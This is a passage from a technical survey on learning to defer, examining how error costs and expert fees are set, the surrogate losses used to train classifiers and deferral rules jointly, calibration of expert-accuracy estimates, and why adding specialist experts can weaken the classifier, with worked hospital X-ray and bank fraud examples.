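| From model clears to B | 0.032 | 0.0033 |
| From B to A | 0.444 | 0.074 |
| From A to model flags | 0.933 | 0.583 |

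When both errors cost the same, B handles most of the doubtful transactions because B rarely flags a legitimate one. When a missed fraud costs ten times as much as a false alarm, B should handle only the least suspicious transactions, because B misses 40% of frauds. A transaction with a 30% chance of being fraudulent moves from B to A solely because the error costs changed.

Some work on unequal costs uses a single error rate for the human. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) defines the cost of deferral as a review fee plus the human's error rate times the cost of an error on the true class. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) also assumes that the reviewer's errors don't depend on the true class.

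This works with one reviewer, but with A and B it would make the same analyst cheaper for every transaction and at every value of c, because each analyst's overall error rate would be multiplied by the same expected error cost. The share of fraud in the transactions used to measure those rates would determine which analyst was cheaper. If half were fraudulent, A's rate would be 17.5% and B's 21%, so A would be cheaper. If only 1% were fraudulent, A's rate would be about 30% and B's about 2.4%, so B would be cheaper. Alves and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each analyst separate rates for missed frauds and false alarms.

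Even with a single reviewer who is never wrong, unequal error costs mean that the model's two answers need different confidence thresholds. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* shows that the reviewer should see a case when the probability that the model is wrong, multiplied by the cost of that error, exceeds the cost of review. With the costs above and a review cost of 0.5, a transaction that the model would clear should go to the reviewer if the chance of a mistake is above 5%, while one that it would flag should go only if the chance is above 50%.

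### Rescaling the costs

Multiplying every cost by the same positive number leaves the rule unchanged. For example, if a reading costs the hospital £10 and a mistake costs £200, it can use 10 and 200, or divide both by 200 and use 0.05 and 1. Adding the same amount to the cost of every option for a given input also leaves the rule unchanged.

Rescaling only the experts' costs changes the rule. Suppose each error costs 1, an expert is wrong 10% of the time on some input and charges 0.3, and the classifier is wrong 35% of the time. The expert's expected cost is 0.40 and the classifier's is 0.35, so the classifier should answer. Dividing the expert's costs by 1.3, so that they never exceed 1, lowers its expected cost to 0.31, and the system defers. The expert's mistakes now count for 0.77 each, while the classifier's still count for 1.

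Mao and colleagues' two-stage analysis assumes that each expert's cost lies between 0 and 1, but a wrong expert with a fee of 0.3 costs 1.3. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* makes the same assumption and notes that normalising the costs can satisfy it. Normalising is harmless in that paper's setting because every option is an expert, so all the costs can be divided by the same number. A system with a separate classifier must divide the classifier's costs by that number too. Capping the expert's cost at 1 is not a good alternative, because it removes the fee whenever the expert is wrong.

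Class-dependent costs make this error worse. Suppose the bank's developers want the system to be more careful about fraud, so they charge 10 for a fraud that an analyst misses but leave the model's own misses at 1. Clearing a transaction then costs p. Asking B costs at least 4p, so it is never worthwhile. Asking A costs 0.5p + 0.30(1 − p), which is less than p only when p > 0.375. The model would therefore clear every transaction with a fraud probability of up to 37.5%, when the correct limit is 0.33%.

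### Why a costly class differs from a common one

In the fraud example, the costs and the probability enter only through t = cp/(1 − p). Making a missed fraud ten times as expensive therefore moves the boundaries exactly as if the odds of fraud had risen tenfold for every transaction. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) state the general principle for ordinary two-class classification, which is that the optimisation problem stays the same as long as the ratio of frequency times cost does. Alves and colleagues use a common training method based on this principle, which gives more weight to examples from the costly class.

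With fees, the equivalence breaks down. Suppose both analysts charge 0.05 and a missed fraud costs 10. The boundary between A and automatic flagging lies where

0.5p + 0.30(1 − p) + 0.05 = 1 − p,

which gives p = 0.542. Now treat the higher cost as a tenfold rise in the odds of fraud, with equal error costs and the same fee. The boundary in terms of the inflated probability is 0.867, which corresponds to odds of 6.5. Dividing by ten gives real odds of 0.65, or p = 0.394. Between 0.394 and 0.542 this system would flag transactions automatically when asking A would be cheaper. At p = 0.45, for instance, flagging costs 0.55 and asking A costs 0.44.

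Weighting by cost changes the unit from one input to the next. For a transaction with fraud probability p, the weights add up to 10p + (1 − p), and converting them back into probabilities means dividing both the weights and the fee by this sum. At p = 0.45 the sum is 5.05, so the fee should shrink from 0.05 to about 0.01. A real increase in fraud would have left the fee at 0.05. Even without fees, the sum matters when experts have limited time, because the system must compare how much deferring would save on different inputs.

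With three or more classes, it may be impossible to represent the error costs by changing the class frequencies. Giving more weight to tumours multiplies the cost of every missed tumour by the same factor, so it cannot penalise calling a tumour "clear" more than calling it "pneumonia".

Weighting also changes what the model's output means. In Alves and colleagues' main scenario, a false alarm costs 0.057 times as much as a missed fraud. A score of 0.5 from a classifier trained with those weights corresponds to an estimated fraud probability of about 5.4%. Someone who read the scores as probabilities would greatly overestimate the amount of fraud.

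### Who sets the costs

In principle, whoever bears the consequences should set the costs. A hospital can work out a fee from a doctor's time, but setting the cost of a missed tumour relative to a false alarm requires a judgement about harm to patients. This ratio cannot be worked out from the labels and expert answers in the training data.

A limit on the experts' time can also determine the fee. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* shows that when one model passes inputs to another, any cap on the share of inputs deferred is equivalent to some fee, under mild conditions. Suppose a doctor can read 20% of the scans. The best policy is to rank the scans by how much the doctor's accuracy exceeds the classifier's, and defer the top 20%. If the doctor's advantage at the cut-off is 12 percentage points, a fee of 0.12 leads to the same deferrals. The fee is how much the system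 would gain if the doctor could read one more scan. A constant fee works for an average workload, but Alves and colleagues argue that it is unsuitable when the experts available change from day to day.

The true costs are often unknown. Alves and colleagues had no figures for the cost of a missed fraud or a false alarm, so they derived the ratio between the two from a performance target. The target in the benchmark they used was to catch as many frauds as possible while wrongly rejecting no more than 5% of honest applications. They found the score threshold t at which their model met this limit. A threshold of t is optimal when a false alarm costs t/(1 − t) times as much as a missed fraud. This gave a ratio of 0.057, which means a missed fraud costs about 17.5 times as much as a false alarm.

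They point out that a different classifier would have a different threshold and so imply a different ratio for the same task, which means a bank that replaced its model would appear to have changed its view of how bad fraud is. They therefore repeated the tests with ratios five times smaller and five times larger, which is sensible given how uncertain the original figure is.

Benchmarks often set fees by convention. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* sets fees of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 according to how many classes each simulated expert covers, not how much work an answer takes. With these fees, perfect routing gives an average loss of 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54 even though every answer is right, so this loss is not an error rate. For its three language models, the paper sets fees of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1, from the largest to the smallest. The fee for the largest model thus equals the loss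 from a wrong answer. Choosing it over the smallest lowers the expected loss only if it is more than 90 percentage points more likely to be right, a trade-off few users of language models would accept.

Mao and colleagues list as a limitation of their 2023 study that the cost function is not fixed and is typically determined through cross-validation. This means trying several values and keeping the one that performs best on data held back from training.

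Developers who choose the fee by cross-validation need a performance measure that doesn't include the fee, such as accuracy together with the share of inputs deferred. For any given routing policy, the deferral loss is the error rate plus the fees paid, so lowering the fee can never increase the loss. Choosing the fee with the lowest loss would therefore always lead to a fee of zero. When developers use a separate measure, the fee controls how often the system defers and no longer represents the value of an expert's time.

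In their experiments, Mao and colleagues used the same three expert architectures on two sets of small images, with fees of 0.10 to 0.14 for SVHN, which contains house numbers, and 0.30 to 0.34 for CIFAR-10. The fees rise slightly with the size of the expert, but they stay close to the classifier's error rate, which was about 9% on SVHN and 29% on CIFAR-10. Mao and colleagues explain that a fee close to this error rate balances higher accuracy against the amount of deferral, and they report that nearby values gave similar results. The fees probably don't represent running costs, since those should not be almost three times as high on one dataset as on the other for the same kinds of network.

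On CIFAR-10, the classifier alone got 70.56% right. Adding three experts raised this to 77.68% without fees but only to 72.42% with them. Which result is better depends on whether an expert's answer really costs about a third as much as a mistake.

Mozannar and Sontag's training method also has an adjustable weight on the examples that the expert gets right. Changing this weight encourages or discourages deferral, and they recommend tuning it like any other training setting. A system can therefore defer more or less often than its stated costs would justify.

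*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* avoids committing to a single fee by varying it and plotting the error rate against the share of inputs deferred. A hospital could then pick the point on the curve that suits its staff. This works less well with several experts, because each has a separate fee and the results no longer form a single curve. Mao and colleagues left a principled way of choosing the costs to future work, and Mao's 2025 thesis still offers error plus fee as one natural choice among many.

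## Training the classifier and the deferral rule together

To train the classifier and the router together, one model can score all K + J options, i.e. every class and every expert.

### Each expert as an extra class

An ordinary network for the hospital's X-rays produces three scores, one per class, and outputs the class with the highest score. To let it defer, the hospital adds a fourth score for Doctor 1 and a fifth for Doctor 2. The system then sends the image to a doctor if that doctor's score is the highest, and otherwise names the highest-scoring class. As Mozannar and Sontag point out, this requires only a larger output layer and a different loss, so it adds almost no computation.

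Write g_1, …, g_{K+J} for the scores on an input x, the first K for the classes and the last J for the experts. The *softmax* function turns them into positive outputs that add up to one:

s_i = exp(g_i) / Σ_k exp(g_k),

where the sum runs over all K + J options. If every cost lies between 0 and 1, the cross-entropy surrogate on one training record is

−log s_y − Σ_j (1 − c_j(x, y)) log s_{K+j}.

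The first term rewards a high output for the true class, as in ordinary training. Each remaining term rewards a high output for one expert, with a weight that shrinks as that expert's cost grows. With the zero-one cost, the weight is 1 if the expert was right on that record and 0 otherwise. Verma and colleagues proved that this version is Bayes-consistent for several experts, and *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* extended the result to general costs.

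To see why minimising this loss gives the best rule, fix x and average over the true class and the experts' answers. Let A_j(x) be one minus the expected cost of expert j, which is simply Acc_j(x) when the cost is zero-one. The average loss is

−Σ_k η_k(x) log s_k − Σ_j A_j(x) log s_{K+j}.

Each option now has a coefficient w_i, either a class probability or an A_j. Moving a tiny amount of output from option i to option k raises the loss by w_i/s_i per unit moved and lowers it by w_k/s_k. At the minimum no such move can help, so the ratio w_i/s_i is the same for every option and each output is proportional to its coefficient. The class probabilities add up to one, so the coefficients add up to 1 + Σ_j A_j(x), and

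s_k = η_k(x) / (1 + Σ_j A_j(x)),  s_{K+j} = A_j(x) / (1 + Σ_j A_j(x)).

All the outputs have the same denominator, so the option with the highest output also has the largest η_k or A_j and is therefore the Bayes-optimal choice.

For the ambiguous X-ray, the coefficients are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 for the classes, 0.74 for Doctor 1 and 0.7425 for Doctor 2. Dividing by their sum, 2.4825, gives outputs of 0.201, 0.181, 0.020, 0.298 and 0.299. Doctor 2 again has the largest output, by 0.001.

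The hospital doesn't have to supply the doctors' per-class accuracies. Doctor 1 was right on half of the tumours in the records, so the loss rewards a higher output for Doctor 1 on half of those records. If Doctor 1's accuracy also depends on the size of the shadow, the model can learn that from the same loss.

Mozannar and Sontag compared this method with training a classifier and a model of the expert separately, then deferring to whichever was more confident. On CIFAR-10, with a simulated expert who was perfect on some classes and guessed on the rest, joint training was about one percentage point more accurate on average. With only 2,000 training images and an expert who knew five classes, joint training reached 70.12% accuracy, compared with 62.33% for separate training. They attributed this partly to training one network instead of two.

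### Fees and unequal error costs

The weight 1 − c_j turns negative when a cost exceeds 1, as when an expert who charges a fee is wrong. The loss then falls without limit as that expert's output approaches zero. Mozannar and Sontag's general form avoids this. Let c(i) be the cost of option i on a given record and c_max the highest of the K + J costs. The loss is

−Σ_i (c_max − c(i)) log s_i.

By the same argument, each output at the minimum is proportional to the expected value of c_max − c(i), given x. The expectation of c_max is the same for every option, so the option with the lowest expected cost has the highest output. When no cost exceeds 1, naming a wrong class has the highest cost, so c_max is 1 and the formula reduces to the cross-entropy surrogate above.

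A class-dependent cost matrix enters through c(i). Naming class k costs C(y, k), and deferring to expert j costs C(y, m_j) + β_j. Take the hospital that charges 10 for telling a tumour patient that the lungs are clear and 1 for any other mistake, with no fees. On a tumour that Doctor 1 called pneumonia and Doctor 2 diagnosed correctly, the weights are:

| Option | Cost | Weight in the loss |
|---|---|---|
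| Name pneumonia | 1 | 9 |
| Name tumour | 0 | 10 |
| Name clear | 10 | 0 |
| Defer to Doctor 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Defer to Doctor 2 | 0 | 10 |

The formula includes the doctors' answers rather than their confusion matrices, so the model learns which mistakes each doctor tends to make.

Large costs make the deferral rule harder to learn accurately. On the ambiguous X-ray, Doctor 1's expected cost is 0.8675, and Doctor 2's is 0.2575 if Doctor 2 labels every missed tumour "pneumonia". At the minimum of the loss, their outputs are 0.231 and 0.265, respectively. Doctor 1's expected cost is more than three times Doctor 2's, yet the outputs differ by only 0.034, so a small fitting error could send the image to the wrong doctor.

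### Reading an expert's accuracy from the outputs

A hospital may want to know how likely the chosen doctor is to be right, for example to warn staff about risky cases or to decide which deferrals to drop on a busy day. The system's estimates of this probability are *calibrated* if they match how often the doctor is right, so that the doctor is right in about 70% of the cases where the system estimates a 70% chance.

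With the zero-one cost, rearranging the formulas for the minimum gives

Acc_j(x) = s_{K+j} / (s_1 + … + s_K),

the expert's output divided by the total output of the classes. For Doctor 1 this is 0.298/0.403 = 0.74, as it should be. But a trained model never reaches the minimum exactly, and nothing in the softmax function keeps this ratio below one. With a single expert, any output above one half implies an accuracy of more than 100%.

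Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, illustrate the problem with an expert who is always right and a classifier that guesses at random between two classes. The correct outputs are 0.25 for each class and 0.50 for deferral. A network might easily produce 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 instead, which seems reasonable because the expert is better than the classifier. The network would still defer correctly, but its outputs would imply a 900% probability that the expert is right.

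Verma and Nalisnick simulated an expert on CIFAR-10 who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the other five. The estimate of the expert's accuracy exceeded one on 39.4% of the test images. Even after they capped it at one, the average gap between estimated and actual accuracy was 7.58 percentage points. In a similar test with a skilled expert, using the expert's raw output as the estimate gave a gap of 37 points.

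With several experts, the accuracy estimates also share a denominator. If training makes the total output of the classes too small, the estimates are too high for every expert. Verma and colleagues tested this with four simulated experts, one of whom always guessed. As they made the other three more accurate, the softmax model's error in estimating the guesser's accuracy grew almost in step, so a user would see an above-chance estimate for an expert with no skill.

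### Asking a separate question about each option

Verma and Nalisnick's alternative is the *one-versus-all* loss, which turns each score into the answer to its own yes-or-no question. For a class the question is whether the input belongs to it, and for an expert it is whether the expert is right. With φ(g) = log(1 + exp(−g)), the loss adds φ(g) for every question whose answer is yes and φ(−g) for every question whose answer is no:

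φ(g_y) + Σ_{k≠y} φ(−g_k) + Σ_j [1{m_j = y} φ(g_{K+j}) + 1{m_j ≠ y} φ(−g_{K+j})].

If the answer to a question is yes with probability w, the expected loss for that question is lowest when its score g satisfies 1/(1 + exp(−g)) = w. Applying this function to each score therefore gives an estimate, always between 0 and 1, of one class probability or one expert's accuracy. A higher score means a higher probability, so choosing the highest score again gives the Bayes-optimal rule. On the ambiguous X-ray, the ideal estimates are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 for the classes and 0.74 and 0.7425 for the experts.

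In the CIFAR-10 test, this loss reduced the calibration gap from 7.58 to 3.01 points. It also estimated the guesser's accuracy well, no matter how good the other three experts became. However, the class estimates no longer have to add up to one. Verma and Nalisnick also warn that one-versus-all classifiers may do worse when data are scarce or some classes are very rare.

A better-calibrated system can still make worse decisions, because routing depends only on which score is highest. When Verma and colleagues trained systems with up to 20 copies of the same expert, the softmax estimates were always less accurate, off by about 4.5 points compared with 2 for the other method. Yet with 20 copies, the softmax system answered more inputs correctly.

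*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* argues that softmax did not cause the bad estimates. It studies a family of losses from *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*. Each loss applies a standard multi-class loss to the true class, and again to the "defer" option if the expert was right. The paper proves that if the multi-class loss treats all its options interchangeably, the resulting estimate of the expert's accuracy has no upper limit, with or without softmax. The options are not interchangeable, because the class probabilities must add up to one and the expert's accuracy is a separate number.

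Capping the estimate at 100% doesn't make it accurate. If an expert is right 60% of the time and the model's estimate is 140%, the capped estimate is still 40 percentage points too high.

Their remedy, for a single expert, keeps softmax for the classes and changes it for the expert. The class outputs are an ordinary softmax over the K class scores alone. Let R be the sum of exp(g_k) over all the classes except the highest-scoring one. The expert's output is then

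exp(g_{K+1}) / (exp(g_{K+1}) + R).

The expert's output always lies between 0 and 1. The top class's output has the same form, with that class's score in place of the expert's, so whichever has the higher score also has the higher output. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy on the classes plus a yes-or-no loss on whether the expert is right. It is Bayes-consistent, and at its minimum the outputs equal the true probabilities without any conversion.

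One test used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and a simulated expert that was right 75% of the time on 60 classes and guessed on the rest. The method had a calibration gap of 5.58 points, against 18.70 for the original softmax loss, and a system error rate of 22.48%, against 24.05%. When the expert was 94% accurate on those 60 classes, the original loss had a slightly lower error rate, 18.69% against 19.30%, but its calibration gap was still almost twice as large.

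### Why Bayes-consistency is not enough

Bayes-consistency guarantees little about a model restricted to a class H, such as all linear scoring functions or all settings of one network's parameters. The cross-entropy surrogate can fail even when H contains a rule that makes no mistakes.

The trouble comes from its first term, which demands a high output for the true class on every record, including those that an expert should handle. Take a tumour that only Doctor 2 diagnosed correctly, and two models that both send it to Doctor 2:

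| | Output for Doctor 2 | Output for tumour | Cross-entropy surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant model | 0.50 | 0.10 | 3.00 |
| Confident model | 0.96 | 0.01 | 4.65 |

The deferral loss is zero in both cases, but the surrogate penalises the confident model more. To reduce the penalty, a model has to learn to recognise tumours it will never classify. A very flexible model can do this without any other loss, but a limited one may lose accuracy on the inputs it does classify.

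Mozannar and Sontag saw this when they simulated a version of their two-group example with linear models. Over 200 random populations, their Bayes-consistent loss did no better than separate training. They then removed the class term from the loss for every record on which the expert was right, so that the classifier did not have to fit those records. This version beat separate training by 6.39 percentage points on average and matched a system that was given each input's group.

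But this change breaks Bayes-consistency. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time on every class, and the classifier is 95% sure of its answer. Only the records on which the expert was wrong, a tenth of the total, now count towards the class, so its coefficient falls from 0.95 to 0.095. The expert's coefficient is still 0.90, so the system defers even though the classifier is more likely to be right.

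A surrogate is *realizable H-consistent* if, whenever H contains a rule with zero deferral loss, minimising the surrogate within H finds such a rule. This property and Bayes-consistency are independent. Mozannar and Sontag showed this with a loss adapted from Madras and colleagues, which averages the classifier's cross-entropy and the expert's error using the router's weights for each. The loss is realizable H-consistent for linear models and neural networks, but not Bayes-consistent, because cross-entropy and error are on different scales. If a classifier is 90% sure of one of two classes, its expected error is 0.10 but its expected cross-entropy is 0.33, so the router would defer to an expert who is wrong 20% of the time.

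On CIFAR-10 this loss failed in the opposite direction, and the system learned never to defer, because the network's cross-entropy on the training images fell towards zero while the expert's error stayed the same.

*Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (Liu, Regol and colleagues, 2026) keeps this averaging but replaces cross-entropy with a hinge loss. The lowest expected value of the hinge loss is proportional to the classifier's error probability, which makes the comparison fair. The paper proves Bayes-consistency for a router trained jointly with any number of classifiers.

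### Losses with both properties

Mozannar and colleagues showed in 2023 that the earlier Bayes-consistent surrogate losses are not realizable H-consistent. They proposed a realizable H-consistent loss for one expert, but left open whether it is also Bayes-consistent. In *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), Mao, Mohri and Zhong proved that this loss is Bayes-consistent and found a wider family of losses with both properties. They extended the approach to several experts in 2025.

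They begin by rewriting the deferral loss. Let ŷ be the option that the system chooses, which may be a class or an expert. The deferral loss equals

(Σ_j c_j + 1 − J) · 1{ŷ ≠ y} + Σ_j (1 − c_j) · 1{ŷ ≠ y and ŷ ≠ expert j}.

If the system names the true class, every term is zero. If it names a wrong class, the terms add up to 1, and if it defers to expert k, they add up to c_k. The next step is to replace each indicator with a decreasing function Ψ of the outputs that would have avoided the loss:

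(Σ_j c_j + 1 − J) Ψ(s_y) + Σ_j (1 − c_j) Ψ(s_y + s_{K+j}).

The simplest choice is Ψ(u) = 1 − u, and the whole expression then reduces to

1 − s_y − Σ_j (1 − c_j) s_{K+j}.

This is the expected deferral loss of a system that picks an option at random, using the outputs as probabilities. With the zero-one cost, it equals one minus the sum of the outputs for the options that would have been correct. In the tumour example, the loss is 0.40 for the hesitant model and 0.03 for the confident one, which reverses their ranking under cross-entropy. The loss can be low even if the model can no longer recognise a tumour itself, as long as the image goes to Doctor 2.

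The theorem for two or more experts says that the loss is realizable H-consistent under two conditions:

- H is closed under scaling, which means that multiplying all of a model's scores by the same number gives another model in H. Linear models and many neural networks satisfy this.
- Ψ(u) tends to 0 as u approaches 1, and to 1 as u approaches 0. This rules out −log u, which is allowed when there is only one expert.

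The proof starts with a rule that has zero deferral loss and multiplies its scores by an increasingly large factor. The softmax outputs then concentrate on the option the rule chooses. If that option is the true class, every Ψ tends to 0. If it is an expert with zero cost, some terms stay positive and others negative, and they cancel exactly because Ψ(0) = 1. The surrogate can therefore get arbitrarily close to zero within H.

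This is enough for Ψ(u) = 1 − u, where the surrogate cannot be negative and is small only if the deferral loss is small. The paper also applies the theorem to Ψ(u) = (1 − u^q)/q for other positive q, which meets the second condition after multiplication by q. But for q below 1, the surrogate can be negative when two experts are right on the same record. With q = 0.7 and the output split evenly between them, the rescaled surrogate is −0.23. The proof assumes that the lowest possible value is zero, so for these q it also seems to need the assumption that at most one expert is right on each record. The experts in the paper's tests meet this assumption. Mao and colleagues list overlapping domains among the settings they still want to test.

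The choice Ψ(u) = 1 − u is also Bayes-consistent. For a fixed x, the expected loss is lowest when the best option gets all of the output. On the ambiguous X-ray, Doctor 2 would get an output of 1 despite being only a quarter of a percentage point better than Doctor 1. The output therefore doesn't measure how likely Doctor 2 is to be right, and a hospital that needs this probability would have to estimate it separately.

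The new loss is also harder to optimise. The cross-entropy surrogate is convex in the scores, so gradient descent on a linear model cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The new loss is not convex, and its gradient is small where the model is badly wrong. If a correct option has an output of 0.01, the slope of the loss with respect to that option's score is at most 0.01. Realizable H-consistency describes the minimum and doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. Mozannar and colleagues proved that the problem is hard even with flat boundaries, so we shouldn't expect a loss that is both reliable and easy to minimise.

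Mao and colleagues ran a synthetic test with two experts in which a linear rule made no mistakes. With enough data, training with the new loss came close to 100% accuracy for both q = 0.7 and q = 1, while training with two earlier Bayes-consistent losses levelled off well below that.

### Similar accuracy, very different deferral

Mao and colleagues also compared the three losses on four image datasets where no perfect rule was known to exist. Expert 1 always answers with one of the first 30% of the classes, and is right whenever the true class is among them. Expert 2 does the same for the next 30%. Neither can help with the remaining 40%, and neither charges a fee. The table gives the system accuracy, followed by the coverage, which is the share of images that the classifier answered itself:

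| Dataset | Verma and colleagues' loss | *Principled Approaches* loss | New loss, Ψ(u) = 1 − u |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.85% / 62.88% | 91.98% / 66.63% | 92.21% / 38.79% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.13% / 39.77% | 64.93% / 49.19% | 65.39% / 34.38% |
| SVHN | 95.91% / 64.66% | 95.78% / 78.93% | 96.08% / 27.11% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 50.61% / 46.96% | 50.89% / 45.56% | 51.13% / 21.68% |

The new loss gives the highest accuracy each time, but the margins are small and the authors describe the results only as comparable. Coverage differs much more. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, the classifier answered 79% of the images when trained with one loss and 27% when trained with another.

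As in the ten-class example, these experts are free and always right within their domains, so the ideal rule can defer every image whose most probable class lies in one of those domains. On SVHN, the system trained with the new loss came close to this policy, sending 43% of the images to Expert 1 and 29% to Expert 2. Their domains contain roughly 42% and 30% of the images, judging by a related test in which a third expert covered the remaining classes.

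The other systems departed from the ideal rule on a large share of the images but lost almost no accuracy. Most house numbers are easy to read, so the classifier and the right expert would both give the correct answer. Rules that differ only on such images have nearly the same accuracy, so the details of the surrogate loss and the training determine which one a system learns.

On SVHN, the new loss deferred an extra 51.8% of the images compared with the *Principled Approaches* loss and gained 0.30 percentage points of accuracy. If a mistake costs 1, the extra deferrals are worthwhile only if each costs less than about 0.006. At a fee of 0.10 per deferral, the average cost of the two trained systems would be 0.112 for the new loss and 0.063 for the older one. Retraining with the fee included would change both figures. A hospital that compared only the accuracies would not notice that one system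 needs its doctors to read more than three times as many images.

*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization* reports the same pattern in reverse, with a new loss that defers less. On CIFAR-100, with an expert who was 94% accurate on 20 classes and guessed on the others, the original softmax loss had an error rate of 24.58% and a coverage of 77.72%, while the new loss had 24.54% and 98.16%. The paper presents the higher coverage as an advantage, but its objective included no fee for deferring, so by that objective the two systems are about equally good. The ideal rule would probably also defer more than 2% of the images to an expert this accurate on a fifth of the classes.

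Coverage matters once the expert's time is limited. When each system could defer at most 10% of the images, the error rate of the system trained with the original loss rose from 24.58% to 31.68%, while that of the system trained with the new loss stayed the same. The first system's classifier had to label about 12% of the images itself instead of deferring them. This added 7.1 percentage points of error, so it must have got at least 58% of those images wrong. The classifier had become weak on the inputs that the system normally deferred, which does no harm as long as the expert is always available.

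## Why adding specialists can weaken the classifier

Adding an expert can make a trained system worse, partly by weakening its classifier, even though it never makes the Bayes-optimal rule worse. Liu and colleagues showed this in February 2026 with a pool of simulated dog specialists.

### Twenty dog specialists

The classifier was MobileNet-v2, a small image-recognition network, trained on ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes include 120 dog breeds. Each expert specialised in five breeds, and no two experts shared a breed. On its own breeds, an expert was right 85% of the time according to the paper's opening figure, or 88% according to the description of the runs below. It was right 75% of the time on other dogs and guessed on everything else. There was no fee for consulting an expert.

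The table gives the system accuracy followed by the coverage, averaged over three runs, for the two standard surrogates from the previous section:

| Surrogate | 4 experts | 12 experts | 20 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 57.26% / 89.08% | 53.64% / 88.50% | 52.00% / 88.51% |
| One-versus-all | 54.23% / 88.45% | 42.34% / 85.74% | 33.44% / 83.90% |

Increasing the number of experts from 4 to 20 raises the number of breeds the specialists cover from 20 to 100. On the 80 new breeds, the best available expert's accuracy rises from 75% to 88%. Those breeds make up 8% of the images, so the ideal rule could gain at most about one percentage point. But the softmax system lost 5 points and the one-versus-all system lost 21.

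The paper also plots the accuracy of the classifier alone, which falls steadily with both surrogates and more sharply with one-versus-all. This drop would be harmless if the classifier had become worse only on the images that the experts answer.

Here, however, the classifier also got worse on the images it answered. With 4 experts, the one-versus-all system was wrong on 45.77% of all images and its classifier answered 88.45% of them, so the classifier was wrong on at most 52% of the images it answered. With 20 experts, it was wrong on at least 60% of the images it answered, even if the experts got every deferred image wrong.

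The same thing happened on a smaller scale with CIFAR-100. Each expert specialised in two of 50 biological classes, with 94% accuracy on those two and 75% on the other 48. Going from 4 to 20 experts raised the softmax system's error rate from 18.48% to 21.13%.

### What the experts do to the training loss

At the minimum of the softmax surrogate, each class output is the class probability divided by 1 + Σ_j Acc_j(x). With one expert, this divisor is at most 2. With 20 dog specialists and a picture of a dog, it is about 16. The gap between any two class outputs shrinks by the same factor.

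Montreuil and colleagues give an example with two classes, whose probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40, and one expert who is right 90% of the time. The class outputs are 0.60/1.9 = 0.316 and 0.40/1.9 = 0.211. If four exact copies replace the expert, the best decision stays the same, but the divisor rises from 1.9 to 4.6 and the class outputs fall to 0.130 and 0.087. The gap between them shrinks from 0.105 to 0.043. Liu and colleagues argue that this makes a network trained on limited data more likely to confuse the right class with another.

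This can't be the whole explanation. The two outputs are still in the ratio 3 to 2, so the difference between the underlying scores, log(0.60/0.40), is the same for any number of experts. Let S be the total output of the classes. The first term of the surrogate then splits into two parts:

−log s_y = −log(s_y / S) − log S.

The ratio s_y/S is a softmax over the class scores alone, so the first part is the loss that an ordinary classifier minimises. The experts affect only the second part and their own terms. If the class scores and the expert scores came from separate networks that could represent any function, extra experts wouldn't worsen the ranking of the classes.

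In practice one network computes all the scores, and extra experts take up more of its training. Montreuil and colleagues show that when n experts are right on a record, the softmax surrogate gives that record 1 + n times its usual weight. If six of eight experts are right, the record counts seven times as much as in ordinary training.

This effect is large for the dog specialists. On average, three out of four of them are right about a dog, and they are almost never right about anything else. With 4 experts, a dog contributes about four terms to the loss, while any other image contributes about one. Dogs are 12% of the images but 35% of the terms. With 20 experts, they are 69% of the terms, so most of the training signal concerns dogs, although the classifier has to label nearly all the other images without help. This probably explains much of the softmax system's decline.

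It is harder to explain why one-versus-all lost the most accuracy. When its loss is minimized, its class estimates are the true class probabilities, undivided, and every image contributes the same number of terms. During training, however, the estimates need not add up to one. In an example from Montreuil and colleagues, three classes have estimates of 0.77, 0.73 and 0.69, and the system keeps an image that it should send to an expert who is right 70% of the time. Such estimates could cause bad routing, but they wouldn't make the classifier rank the classes badly. Perhaps accuracy falls because the shared network has to fit 20 noisy targets for experts as well as 1,000 for classes.

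### A related failure with one expert and a fee

Underfitting can also occur with a single expert if that expert charges a fee. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, traced this to how the surrogate loss handles costs above 1.

In the general form of the surrogate, an option's weight is the highest cost on the record minus the option's own cost. If the expert is wrong and charges a fee β, the highest cost is 1 + β. Naming a wrong class costs 1, so every wrong class gets a weight of β. Training then rewards the network for giving some output to every class, which is a form of *label smoothing*. For an input that the expert always gets wrong, the output for class k at the minimum is

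(η_k + β) / (1 + Kβ).

Suppose there are 100 classes, two with probabilities 0.60 and 0.40 and the rest with probability zero, and the fee is 0.1. The outputs for the two likely classes are 0.064 and 0.045, and the other 98 classes share the remaining 0.89. The fee also lowers the ratio between the two likely classes from 1.5 to 1.4, whereas adding experts leaves it unchanged. A fee of 0.5 would lower it to 1.22. In Mozannar and Sontag's original version of the loss, the smoothing applies only to records that the expert gets wrong.

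Narasimhan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, using a small network as the classifier and a larger one as the expert. As they raised the fee for deferring from 0 towards 1, the classifier became much less accurate, even on its training images. At high fees, systems trained with the softmax and one-versus-all surrogates did worse than an ordinary classifier that never deferred.

Their remedy is to leave the fee out until the classifier has been trained, which they do in two ways:

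- *Threshold correction* trains one network without a fee to estimate the class probabilities and the expert's error rate. The system then defers when the classifier's estimated chance of error is at least the expert's estimated error rate plus β. The same network works for any fee.
- *Rejector training* also starts from a network trained without a fee. It freezes the class scores and trains only the deferral score, using the classifier's actual errors and the expert's full cost.

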